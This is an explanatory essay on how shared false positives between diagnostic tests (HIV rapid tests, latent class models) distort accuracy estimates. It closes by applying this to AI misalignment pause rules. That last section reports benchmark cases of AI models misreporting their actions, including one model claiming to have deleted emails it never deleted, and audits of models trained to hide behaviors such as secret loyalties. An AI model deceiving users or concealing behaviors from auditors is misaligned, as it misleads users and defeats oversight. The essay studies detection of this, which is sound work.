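Using a third test as a tie-breaker nearly doubles the number of false diagnoses, even if all errors are independent. If each test has 98% specificity, two tests in sequence are both falsely reactive for 0.04% of uninfected people. The tie-breaker adds people who are reactive on the first test, nonreactive on the second and reactive on the third. They make up 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0392%, of uninfected people, which brings the total to 0.0792%. If the clinic runs the first two tests simultaneously and sends every disagreement to the third, the total is about 0.118%, nearly three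 times the rate without a tie-breaker.

Almost everyone who needs the tie-breaker is uninfected. Suppose 10,000 people take tests with 99% sensitivity, and 1% of them have HIV. About 195 people will be reactive on the first test and nonreactive on the second, and only one of them will be infected. The tie-breaker will probably be reactive for that person, but also for about four of the others, so only one in five of the people it adds to the positive diagnoses will have HIV.

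Shared false reactivity makes this worse, because uninfected people who get the tie-breaker test have already had one false reactive result. Shanks, Klarkowski and O'Brien argue that cross-reacting antibodies bind unpredictably to different kits, so the diagnosis depends on chance.

Ethiopia's national algorithm started with a test called KHB, followed by Stat-Pak if KHB was reactive, with Uni-Gold as a tie-breaker if the two disagreed. *Evaluation of HIV testing algorithms in Ethiopia* (Shanks, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2015) assessed this algorithm in 2,620 people at two sites, 7.7% of whom had HIV. The laboratory ran all three tests on every KHB-positive sample and on a tenth of the KHB-negative ones. It used the Western blot as the reference standard, and PCR where the blot was indeterminate.

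| Rule for a positive diagnosis | False diagnoses | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| KHB and Stat-Pak both reactive | 1 | 99.5% |
| KHB and Uni-Gold both reactive | 16 | 92.6% |
| KHB and Stat-Pak, with Uni-Gold as tie-breaker | 16 | 92.7% |

KHB was falsely reactive for 23 people. Stat-Pak was also reactive for one of them, and Uni-Gold for 16. As the tie-breaker, Uni-Gold therefore overturned 15 correct negative results from Stat-Pak, and it detected no infection that the first two tests had missed.

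Uni-Gold's specificity was 99.0%, almost the same as KHB's 99.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of shared false positives would have been about 0.2, not 16. A testing program that considered only each test's specificity would have had no reason to avoid the pair.

The protein involved also seems to have differed from the one in Bukavu. Eleven of the 16 people with false positives had antibodies that bound to p24 on the Western blot, and none had a gp41 band. All 16 had at least one weak line, so Shanks, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend treating weak results as indeterminate. Weak results should not count as negative, because 5 of the 21 people with a weak positive result under the national algorithm did have HIV.

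Other programs have had similar trouble with tie-breakers. Shanks, Siddiqui and colleagues cite one study from Uganda and another from Zambia and Rwanda, in which nearly half of the people with two reactive results out of three were uninfected. *To err is human, to correct is public health*, a systematic review of 64 studies, found that poor testing strategies were the most common factor in reported misdiagnoses, and singled out tie-breakers as a source of false positives.

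### A model in which errors recur

Requiring three reactive tests avoids the tie-breaker problem, but shared errors can still make this approach less reliable. *The Cost of Not Retesting* (Eaton, Johnson and Gregson, 2017) models this effect using tests with 98% specificity. It assumes that after one false positive, the next test has an extra 20% chance of repeating the error and otherwise errs at its usual rate of 2%.

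The chance that the second test repeats a false positive is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 21.6%. For tests with equal specificity, this is equivalent to a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. The third test has the same chance of repeating the second test's error. All three tests therefore give false positives for 0.02 × 0.216 × 0.216, or 0.093%, of uninfected people.

If 1% of 10,000 people have HIV, 9,900 are uninfected and about 9.2 of them get a false diagnosis. If the tests' errors were independent, only about 0.08 would. The three tests detect about 97 of the 100 infections, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 91.3%, below WHO's target of 99%.

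Eaton, Johnson and Gregson assumed the 20%, choosing values that would produce roughly the accuracy that testing programs had reported. They meant the 20% to represent human error and working conditions that affect otherwise independent tests.

Measurements from laboratories show that the true figure varies greatly between kits. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* includes results for eight rapid tests on specimens from six African sites. Determine was falsely reactive on 124 specimens. Of those, the Vikia test was also reactive on 37%, Uni-Gold on 9% and Stat-Pak on 5%. In the Ethiopian study, Uni-Gold repeated 70% of KHB's false reactions, while Stat-Pak repeated 4%. So 20% is a reasonable middle value, but it could be far too high or too low for a particular pair. (The six sites also supplied an unusually large share of specimens with inconclusive results, which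 may have affected these percentages.)

The model also assumes that the third test's error depends only on the second test's result. If an antibody in the client's blood caused the first two errors, it may well cause a third. Suppose instead that 20% of the first test's errors have a lasting cause that affects every test, and the rest recur only by chance. Two tests then give exactly the same result as in the original model, but three do not:

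| Assumption | False diagnoses per 10,000 people, two tests | False diagnoses per 10,000 people, three tests | PPV, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 4 | 0.08 | 99.9% |
| Each error has an extra 20% chance of recurring on the next test | 43 | 9.2 | 91.3% |
| 20% of first errors recur on every test | 43 | 40 | 71% |

A study of two tests could not distinguish the last two cases. The results from the six sites suggest that a third test usually helps. Simulated algorithms that required three reactive tests had PPVs from 98.7% to 100%, although HIV was much more common at those sites than in this example and the researchers had chosen the kits using local results. Still, 62 specimens were falsely reactive on at least three of the eight tests, so some errors persist across several kits.

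*A Commitment to HIV Diagnostic Accuracy* (Kravitz Del Solar, Parekh and colleagues, 2018) used accuracy figures from the same six-site project and estimated that the effect on US-funded programs would be small. For Baraka, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, it estimated a PPV of 98.9% for an algorithm of Determine, Uni-Gold and Vikia. But it multiplied the error rates as if the tests were independent, which ignores shared false positives. Vikia's false positive rate at Baraka was about 3%, while across the six sites it was falsely reactive on 37% of the specimens that were also falsely reactive on Determine. The true PPV at Baraka is therefore probably lower than 98.9%.

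### Retesting before treatment

WHO recommends that a different health worker repeat the whole testing sequence before a newly diagnosed person starts treatment. In a 2017 model by Eaton and colleagues, this retesting reduces false diagnoses from 9.2 to 0.03 per 10,000 people.

Retesting works so well in the model because errors in the second sequence depend only slightly on errors in the first. For someone with a false diagnosis, the first repeat test has only an extra 5% chance of error, which makes its total chance 6.9%. The other two repeat tests again have a 21.6% chance each. All three will be wrong for only 0.069 × 0.216 × 0.216, or 0.3%, of people with a false diagnosis.

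Retesting is cheap because few people need it. At 1% prevalence, it costs about US$2,000 per 10,000 people tested and prevents about US$58,000 in unnecessary lifetime treatment. At 10% prevalence, with two tests required, it reduces false diagnoses from 38.9 to 0.6.

The 5% is also an assumption, and it is reasonable only if most mistakes come from workers, mislabeled specimens or temporary conditions. A different worker testing fresh blood can avoid those mistakes. If antibodies in the clients' blood caused half of the 9.2 false diagnoses and were still present at the retest, about 4.6 would remain and the PPV would be only about 95%. In Bukavu, repeating the same rapid tests on the same blood exposed none of the errors.

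Retesting finds many mistakes. In Malawi in 2017, 1,481 of 174,078 people who had tested positive (0.9%) turned out to be negative when clinics verified the diagnosis, according to Eaton, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues. A Malawian figure from 2015 was 4.6%. These numbers include only the errors that retesting caught, so a person with false reactions both times would still count as infected.

Some false reactions also disappear with time. Shanks, Klarkowski and O'Brien describe 47 people in three African programs who had lived with a false diagnosis for an average of 484 days. At least six had started HIV treatment. Repeat rapid tests on the 47 were negative. The original results may have come from clinic mistakes or from antibodies that had since faded, but a retest within days of diagnosis would catch only the clinic mistakes.

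### Testing the tests on local blood

Before choosing its test kits, a country can check for shared false reactivity with a **verification study**, in which a laboratory runs all the candidate kits on the same HIV-negative specimens. The country can then avoid kits that often give false reactions and avoid pairing kits that react to the same specimens.

*Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combined verification studies from 14 countries, covering 22 rapid tests. Sixteen of the tests were falsely reactive on fewer than 1% of specimens overall, but the rates varied between countries. The worst test was falsely reactive on 0.5% of specimens in one country and 7.5% in another.

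Shared reactions varied too. Three pairs of tests reacted to the same negative specimens in Mali, but none of these pairs did so in Zambia. Accrombessi and colleagues conclude that countries cannot rely on one another's results. (The study is inconsistent about how common the problem was. Its abstract says that eight countries found shared false reactivity, but its table of results by country lists nine.)

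The difference between Mali and Zambia may be partly chance. If two tests both give a false positive on 1 specimen in 230 in every country, a study of 230 specimens, the median country's sample size, has a 37% chance of finding none. The large differences between countries in individual tests' error rates are stronger evidence that local conditions matter.

These choices depend on very few false reactions, as Cameroon's own study shows. In *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, Awoh, Takou and colleagues (2026) ran eight tests on 100 negative specimens collected in 2021. Four tests had no false reactions, and the worst had four. Two tests, Bioline HIV/Syphilis Duo and one sold as Rapid Test for Antibody to HIV, reacted to the same specimen.

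Awoh and colleagues suggest that the two tests may contain similar proteins, but they did not investigate this. The overlap could also be a coincidence. Given the number of false reactions on each test, independent errors would produce at least one overlap among the eight tests about one time in five. The new national algorithm also lists OraQuick, which was not among the eight, so the study does not show whether OraQuick shares errors with the others.

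### What zero shared reactions can rule out

The true rate of shared reactions can be above zero even when a panel shows none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n specimens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 230 specimens, solving (1 − p)²³⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 1.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of specimens gives approximately the same answer.

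At 1% prevalence, a shared false positive rate of 1.3% would produce about 128 false diagnoses per 10,000 people under a two-test rule, compared with 98 correct ones. The PPV would be only 43%.

| Specimens with no shared false reaction | Highest plausible shared rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 230 | 1.3% |
| 7,500 | 0.04% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Two independent tests, each with 98% specificity, would both give false positives in 0.04% of uninfected people. A PPV of 99% at 1% prevalence requires a shared false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Verification studies are far too small to establish either rate. WHO chose the sample size in its protocol to detect false reactivity of 2% to 8% on individual tests.

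Small panels can still identify the worst pairs of tests. At a shared false-positive rate of 1.5%, as in Bukavu, a panel of 230 samples would show at least one shared false positive 97% of the time. The Ethiopian pair of KHB and Uni-Gold had a shared rate of about 0.7%. For that pair, a panel of 230 would show no shared false positives about one time in five, and a panel of 100 would show none about half the time.

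The way laboratories choose specimens may hide more shared false positives. To keep HIV out of a panel, they first run two other tests and discard any specimen that reacts on either. In Cameroon this removed 25 of 172 specimens. Some presumably came from people with HIV, but others may have come from uninfected people whose antibodies cause several tests to react. Laboratories could identify the uninfected people with RNA tests and keep their specimens in the panel. Otherwise, the 1.3% limit applies only to people who have already tested negative twice, and the rate among all uninfected clients could be higher.

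## Estimating test errors when the true status is unknown

Researchers can count shared errors only among people whose true status they know, and often even the best available test is too inaccurate to establish it. One response is to treat that test's results as the truth anyway. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) gives formulas for the resulting error. In its main example, 10% of people have a condition, the new test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the reference test has only 60% sensitivity but 95% specificity.

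A new test has a true sensitivity of 90%. Among 10,000 people, the reference test is positive for 600 who have the condition and 450 who do not. If the two tests err independently, the new test is positive for 540 of the 600 and 45 of the 450, so it appears to detect 585 of 1,050 cases, a sensitivity of 56%. With the same true sensitivity, it would appear to have 100% sensitivity if it were positive for everyone who tested positive on the reference test.

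A **latent class model** estimates the accuracy of every test without treating any of them as the truth. It assumes that people belong to two unobserved (latent) groups, those with the condition and those without, and uses the frequency of each pattern of results to estimate both the size of the groups and the accuracy of the tests.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose that 10,000 people take three tests. Each test is positive for 2,400 people, each pair is positive together for 1,360, and all three are positive for 1,032. Nobody knows who has the condition, but the analyst assumes that the tests are conditionally independent. The calculation, which rearranges formulas in Subtil and colleagues, has four steps:

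1. **Find how often each pair agrees beyond chance.** Two unrelated tests that are each positive for 24% of people would both be positive for 5.76%. The observed figure is 13.6%, an excess of 0.0784. Under conditional independence, only the true status can cause this excess, which equals p(1 − p)J₁J₂. Here p is the prevalence, and each test's J is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one.
2. **Isolate one test.** Multiplying the excess for tests 1 and 2 by the excess for tests 1 and 3, then dividing by the excess for tests 2 and 3, leaves p(1 − p)J₁². Here that is 0.0784 again, because the three tests are equally accurate.
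3. **Find the prevalence from the triple positives.** The pairs alone cannot distinguish accurate tests for a rare condition from weaker tests for a common one. Let P₁ be the share positive on test 1, P₁₂ the share positive on both tests 1 and 2, and so on. The quantity P₁₂₃ − P₁₂P₃ − P₁₃P₂ − P₂₃P₁ + 2P₁P₂P₃, divided by the square root of the product of the three excesses, equals (1 − 2p)/√[p(1 − p)]. Here it is 1.5, which gives a prevalence of 20%.
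4. **Calculate the accuracy.** Since p(1 − p) is 0.16, J is √(0.0784/0.16), or 0.7. The sensitivity is the share positive plus (1 − p)J, or 0.24 + 0.56 = 80%. The specificity is the share negative plus pJ, or 0.76 + 0.14 = 90%.

A prevalence of 80% would fit the same counts, but only if all three tests were positive more often in healthy people than in sick ones. Analysts rule that out by assuming the tests do better than chance.

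### How many unknowns the data can support

The results of two tests are not enough to estimate their error rates when the true status is unknown. Two tests produce four patterns of results, and because the four shares must add up to 100%, only three can vary independently. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. If the tests' errors may be correlated, there are also two covariances to estimate, for a total of seven unknowns.

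Dendukuri and Joseph illustrate the problem with 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, who took two tests for the intestinal worm *Strongyloides*. A stool examination was positive for 40 of them and a blood test for 125, including 38 who were positive on both. These are three of the infinitely many explanations that fit:

| Assumption | Share infected | Stool examination | Blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
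| The stool examination is perfect | 25% | 100% sensitivity, 100% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 29% specificity |
| The blood test is perfect | 77% | 30% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 100% sensitivity, 100% specificity |
| Everyone is infected | 100% | 25% sensitivity | 77% sensitivity |

The last explanation also requires conditional dependence. If everyone were infected and the tests were independent, about 31 people would be positive on both instead of 38.

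In 1980 Hui and Walter proposed applying two tests to two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three free quantities, for a total of six. The second population adds only one unknown, its prevalence, which brings the unknowns to six as well. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, list the assumptions: the prevalences differ, each test is equally accurate in both populations, and the tests are conditionally independent. Using a third test in a single population also gives as many free quantities as unknowns.

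| Data | Free quantities | Unknowns if tests are independent | Unknowns with covariances for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| Five tests, one population | 31 | 11 | 31 |

The last column includes two covariances for each pair of tests, one among people with the condition and one among people without it. For two populations, these covariances are assumed to be the same in both.

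The data must supply at least as many free quantities as there are unknowns, but that may not be enough. Two tests in three populations would give nine quantities for nine unknowns, including the covariances, yet an analyst still could not determine the dependence from them. In each population, the share of people with each pattern of results is an average of its share among infected and uninfected people, weighted by prevalence. Without conditional independence, an analyst can move the infected and uninfected shares further apart, adjust the prevalences to compensate, and reproduce the data from every population exactly, no matter how many populations there are.

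The assumption of equal accuracy can fail too. In the cattle study by Mainar-Jaime and colleagues, the specificity of two brucellosis tests depended on whether a herd had the *Yersinia* problem, so a Hui–Walter analysis of one herd of each kind would violate this assumption.

### Mistaking shared errors for accuracy

Suppose that three tests, A, B and C, each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 20% of people have the condition. A and B give the same result for every person, while C errs independently of them. A model that assumes conditional independence will estimate that A and B have 100% sensitivity and specificity.

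A and B never disagree, but they sometimes would if they were independent within each group and sometimes wrong. The model can therefore fit the data only by putting everyone who is positive on both into one group and everyone who is negative on both into the other. It labels the first group "diseased" and the second "healthy", which makes A and B correct by definition, whatever their real accuracy. If A were a coin toss and B a copy of it, the model would still estimate that both are perfect.

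The model then counts C's disagreements with A and B as errors, which lowers C's estimated accuracy. C is positive for 1,360 of the 2,400 people in the "diseased" group, so its estimated sensitivity is 57%.

Partial dependence causes a smaller error in the same direction. The next table shows the results of applying the three-test formulas to these tests when A and B are equally correlated in people with and without the condition. Each accuracy cell gives estimated sensitivity, then specificity.

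| True correlation between A and B | Estimated prevalence | Tests A and B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 80% / 90% | 80% / 90% |
| 0.25 | 21.6% | 85% / 93% | 70% / 89% |
| 0.5 | 22.7% | 91% / 96% | 64% / 88% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 100% / 100% | 57% / 86% |

In every row, the model reproduces the observed counts exactly, so checking its fit would not expose the mistake.

The consequences are worse for anyone who plans to use the AND rule. At a correlation of 0.5, A and B both give a false positive for 5.5% of healthy people. An analyst who took the estimated specificity of 96% and multiplied the error rates would predict about 0.2%. This prediction is too low because it ignores the shared errors twice, first in the model that overestimates each test's accuracy and again in the multiplication.

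Schoneberg and colleagues found similar errors when they simulated 10,000 animals given one accurate test and two weaker tests that were often wrong on the same animals. At a prevalence of 40%, estimates of the tests' accuracy from a model that treated the tests as independent were off by up to 20 percentage points. When they simulated three independent tests instead, the model's estimates were within 1 point.

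At a prevalence of 3%, the model estimated the accurate test's sensitivity at 13%, when the true figure was 90%. This happened because the model treated the animals that were positive on both weaker tests as the infected ones. Under the simulation's settings, there would be about 1,300 such animals, of which only about 170 were infected. The accurate test correctly cleared most of the 1,300 and was positive for only about 13%.

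### Adding dependence to the model

Analysts who know how strongly two tests depend on each other can correct the estimates by including the covariances. Usually they do not know, so they have to supply the missing information as **prior distributions**, which describe how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data. Dendukuri and Joseph calculate that a model of two tests with covariances requires informative priors on at least four of its seven unknowns.

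They obtained ranges for the *Strongyloides* tests from specialists in tropical disease and from earlier studies. The stool examination's sensitivity, for example, was probably between 7% and 47%, and the blood test's specificity between 31% and 96%. Nothing was known about the covariances, so they treated every positive value that the accuracies allowed as equally plausible.

| Model | Estimated share infected | 95% interval |
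|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 76% | 52% to 91% |
| Covariances included | 85% | 54% to 99% |
| Random effects | 82% | 52% to 98% |

The **random effects model** represents dependence through a hidden characteristic of each person, such as the severity of an infection, that affects the chance of a positive result on every test. If the characteristic has no effect, the tests are conditionally independent.

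Allowing for dependence raised the estimate and slightly widened the interval. Setting both covariances to their highest possible values raised the estimate further, to 91% in the covariance model and 95% in the random effects model. The results also depended on which expert's range for the blood test's specificity was used. The covariance model's interval for the share infected started at 53% with a pessimistic range (35% to 70%) and at 76% with an optimistic one (70% to 100%).

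Testing more refugees would not have settled the disagreement. In most statistical problems, a large enough sample outweighs the prior, but here many combinations of values fit the data equally well and only the prior favors one over another. Dendukuri and Joseph say that treating the result as the truth "involves a leap of faith".

The data also added little information about the covariances. Among infected people, the experts' central estimates allowed a covariance of 0 to 0.05, and the final 95% interval was 0.01 to 0.05. Twenty years later, Schoneberg and colleagues cited correlations of 0.18 and 0.17 for these two tests as a guide to realistic values. The same correlations can be calculated from Dendukuri and Joseph's median estimates, which relied heavily on the priors. Nobody had confirmed which refugees were infected, although Schoneberg and colleagues described the correlations as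 coming from studies with confirmed disease status.

Schoneberg and colleagues wanted to avoid priors. Their method starts with guesses for the accuracies and covariances, then improves each set in turn while holding the other fixed. With good starting values, it came within 8 percentage points of the truth in the simulation at 40% prevalence. Poor starting values led to wrong answers that fitted the data equally well. Schoneberg and colleagues describe the method as more objective than using priors, but that is hard to accept because the starting guesses determine its answer.

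A good fit doesn't show that a model has the right dependence structure either. According to Subtil and colleagues, Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that models with different dependence structures can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracies. In the table for tests A, B and C, for example, when the true correlation is 0.5, a model with that correlation and a model with none both fit perfectly, but one gives A a sensitivity of 80% and the other 91%. Pepe and Janes, in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concluded that analysts must justify their assumptions about dependence partly from biological knowledge of how the tests work.

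### A simulation with five tests

Five tests provide enough free quantities to estimate a separate correlation between every pair. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares three models on simulated data from five tests. The first assumes that the tests are independent within each true status. The **latent trait model**, a random effects model, uses five numbers to represent the ten correlations within each status. The **multivariate probit model** estimates all ten separately.

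The simulations used a prevalence of 20% and groups of 300 and 3,000 people. In some simulations the tests were independent. In others the correlations varied from 0.10 to 0.65 among people with the condition and half as much among people without it. In the table, "low sensitivity" means 55% to 70%, and "high sensitivity" means 86% to 92.5%. Each figure is the typical error in estimated sensitivity plus the typical error in estimated specificity, in percentage points. The latent trait column covers three choices of prior, and the probit column gives the best of six.

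| Simulated tests | People | Independence model | Latent trait model | Probit model, best prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 300 | 8.8 | 11.6 to 13.1 | 8.7 |
| Independent | 3,000 | 2.9 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Correlated, low sensitivity | 300 | 12.2 | 11.1 to 12.4 | 8.8 |
| Correlated, low sensitivity | 3,000 | 9.3 | 13.3 to 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Correlated, high sensitivity | 300 | 8.5 | 7.7 to 10.7 | 8.0 |
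| Correlated, high sensitivity | 3,000 | 5.6 | 10.3 to 14.5 | 3.5 |

When the tests were correlated, the latent trait model did worse with 3,000 people than with 300, and worse than the model that assumed independence. Its five numbers could not reproduce such varied correlations, so more data concentrated its estimates more tightly around wrong values. For the low-sensitivity tests and 3,000 people, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 53% to 69% of the time. The independence model's intervals for sensitivity contained the true value 29% of the time.

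The probit model was clearly the best choice for correlated tests in the larger groups, but the comparison favored it because Cerullo and colleagues simulated the correlated data from the probit model itself. They also gave every model fairly good prior information about the first test's accuracy. The best probit prior required some correlations to be positive and left others free, and choosing it in practice would require knowing which tests work alike.

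Priors can also have unintended effects. Cerullo and colleagues examined a prior that earlier researchers had recommended for the latent trait model because it seemed vague. The prior implied a median correlation of 0.78 between tests, and the model often failed to converge when they used it.

### Testing only some of the people

Researchers with a good reference standard can avoid latent class models, but their estimates of test errors may still be wrong if they apply the standard only to people with a positive first test. This is called **partial verification**, and it is tempting when the reference standard is expensive or invasive.

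Pokharel and colleagues modelled a COVID-19 antigen test that, among 100,000 people at 20% prevalence, is positive for 14,000 infected people and 2,400 uninfected ones. If a study gives the reference standard only to these 16,400 people, it will not find the 6,000 infected people the antigen test missed, so the test's sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 70%.

Fanshawe and colleagues describe an early method by Levy and Kass for a three-stage program that screened for bacteria in urine and retested only people who tested positive at each stage. The method could estimate prevalence and specificity, but it had to assume that sensitivity was known.

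Checking a random sample of the negatives costs less than checking them all. If researchers check one in ten of the 83,600 people with a negative antigen test, they should find about 600 infections, each of which represents ten. In the Ethiopian HIV study, Shanks, Siddiqui and colleagues similarly ran the other tests on a tenth of the samples that were negative on the first. This works less well for very sensitive tests, because the sample may not include any of the few cases they miss.

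Giving the second test only to people who are positive on the first causes a different problem, because the results can't show whether the second test is poor in general or is repeating the first test's mistakes. Among patients who took the stool test for blood twice, 129 had a false positive on the first test, and 63 of them had another on the second. If only patients with a positive first result had repeated the test, its specificity the second time would have appeared to be 51%, compared with 91% in the full group. Researchers could still have calculated the specificity of the AND rule correctly from the 63 double false positives, provided that they established which patients had cancer.

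**Discrepant analysis** gives a third test only to people whose first two results disagree. When the first two agree, researchers accept the result as correct. Subtil and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration considers this method inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity, although in their main example it did better than other imperfect methods when the tests were independent.

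Discrepant analysis is particularly unsuitable for finding shared errors, since two tests that make the same mistake agree. In the Ethiopian study, it would have counted all 16 false positives shared by the KHB and Uni-Gold tests as HIV infections.

### Seeing the other result

Even if everyone takes every test, the person reading one test may be influenced by the result of another. Suppose two tests each give a false positive for 2% of healthy people and err independently. A technician who knows that the first test was positive may look harder for a faint line on the second. If the technician therefore reads one in ten negative results as positive, the AND rule will give about six times as many false positives, as it did in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1.

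The technician has created conditional dependence between two tests that had none. In a latent class analysis, the extra agreement would make both tests look more accurate. If the technician always copied the first result, this would recreate the case of tests A and B, and both tests would appear perfect.

Error estimates can also be biased if the person reading the reference standard knows the new test's result. If a pathologist is more likely to call an unclear biopsy "cancer" after a positive blood test, the blood test will appear to be right more often than it is.

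Blinding prevents this by hiding the other results from each reader. It also makes the cause of shared errors easier to identify. If the technicians who repeated the rapid HIV tests in Bukavu had been blinded, their agreement with the counselors would have been better evidence that the counselors had read the tests correctly.

A blinded study may underestimate shared errors in practice if clinic staff normally see the first result before reading the second. The clinic can hide the first result, as the study did, or researchers can measure the two tests together again under normal working conditions.

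### Counting the errors directly

The most reliable way to measure shared errors is to run every test on every case, blind each reader to the other results, and establish each case's true status by a method unlikely to make the same mistakes. If that is too expensive, researchers should at least check every case that is positive on all the tests, because these include all the false positives under the AND rule. They can then check a random sample of cases from each of the other combinations of results, including the cases that are negative on all the tests, and report the size of each sample.

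They should also publish the full cross-tabulation of how many cases had each pattern of results, separately for those with and without the condition. This takes only eight numbers for two tests and sixteen for three. From these, readers can calculate the accuracy of any rule for combining the tests. They cannot tell from sensitivities and specificities alone how often the tests err together.

The number of cases with each pattern of test results is worth publishing even when the true status is unknown. Others can then see how much the estimates change under different assumptions about dependence, as Dendukuri and Joseph did with four counts from 162 refugees.

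## Requiring interpretability and behavioral evidence of misalignment to agree

Some AI developers have promised to take a stated action if a stated condition arises, much as a doctor follows a rule for acting on a test result. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) describes these promises. By mid-2024, three leading developers had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans for similar ones.

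A developer could make such a promise about misalignment and use the AND rule to decide when it applies. Under this **agreement requirement**, the developer would have to pause a model's deployment only if **behavioral evidence** (the model's outputs and actions) and **interpretability evidence** (its internal activations or weights) both pointed to misalignment.

No developer appears to have published a framework that contains this requirement. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first shared element it lists is a set of capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do. The comparison includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, but Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according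 to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". This hold put the burden of proof on showing alignment, whereas under the agreement requirement work continues until there is enough evidence of misalignment.

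Two companies could both say that they require the evidence to agree, yet make opposite decisions about every model with discordant results. If one promises to release a model only when both kinds of test find nothing wrong, a single positive result stops the release, which is the OR rule. If the other promises to pause only when both find something wrong, a single negative result lets the release go ahead. Some existing policies require the developer to show that a model is safe. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, lists one that allows general deployment only after a governance body approves a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

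### Translating the medical terms

| In diagnosis | Under the agreement requirement |
|---|---|
| The person tested | One version of an AI model |
| The condition | A stated form of misalignment |
| The two tests | A behavioral test and an interpretability test, each with a threshold for "positive" |
| Sensitivity | The share of misaligned models that a test calls positive |
| False positive rate | The share of aligned models that a test calls positive |
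| Prevalence | The share of tested models that are misaligned |
| Treatment | The pause |

The condition is the hardest of these to define. In April 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released to a limited group of customers. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks but did not believe it had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. By that assessment, Mythos Preview would count as misaligned if the condition were "takes actions its developers would forbid" and as aligned if it were "pursues a hidden long-term goal". Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, so a commitment also has to specify how much misalignment counts.

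The tests also need thresholds, and the choice of threshold can decide the result. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task put the model under some pressure, such as a damaged file or a message from an authority that conflicted with the user's request. Another AI model then compared each model's report to the user with the record of its actions and judged whether the report was misleading. Among the runs the judge could decide, the share judged misleading ranged from 0 of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 114 of 459 (25%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

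| A model tests positive if it misleads the user in | Models positive, of nine |
|---|---|
| Any run | 8 |
| More than 5% of runs | 6 |
| More than 10% of runs | 5 |
| More than 20% of runs | 1 |

Even a high rate of deception would not establish why a model misleads people, because Zhang and colleagues define deception by what the model reports, regardless of intent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread. The model may have deceived the user deliberately, or it may have described its plan as if it had carried it out. Interpretability evidence is attractive partly because it might distinguish the two.

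### How accurate the tests are

Sensitivity and specificity for whole models would require many models of known status, some misaligned and some not. Researchers have measured narrower things.

One interpretability method is a **linear probe**, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and gives a high score when they resemble those in its deceptive training examples. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on transcripts that their AI judge had labeled, supplemented with invented dialogues, and tested them on 332 runs by Gemini models. A probe for outright false claims gave a random deceptive run a higher score than a random other run 97.9% of the time, but its sensitivity depended heavily on the threshold. The table also includes a combined detector, which is positive if this probe or either of two others, for concealment and evasive wording, passes its threshold.

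| False positive rate per neutral turn | False claims detected (37 runs) | Any deception detected (39 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% |

The perfect score at the bottom comes from only 37 runs, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 92%. More importantly, the false positive rates are per turn (one step in a longer task), while the detection rates are per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 5% false positive rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of honest runs of that length, and a 1% rate would produce one in 15%. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower both percentages, but a developer would still need a rule for combining thousands of scores into one judgment about a model.

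Zhang and colleagues also ran these probes on the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts, rather than on the models that had produced the runs. For an agreement requirement, this is closer to a second reading of the same transcript than to an examination of the suspect model. The labels also came from judgments of behavior, so the figures measure how well the probes reproduce those judgments.

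Audits of deliberately altered models come closer to the medical design, because the researchers know what is wrong with each model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

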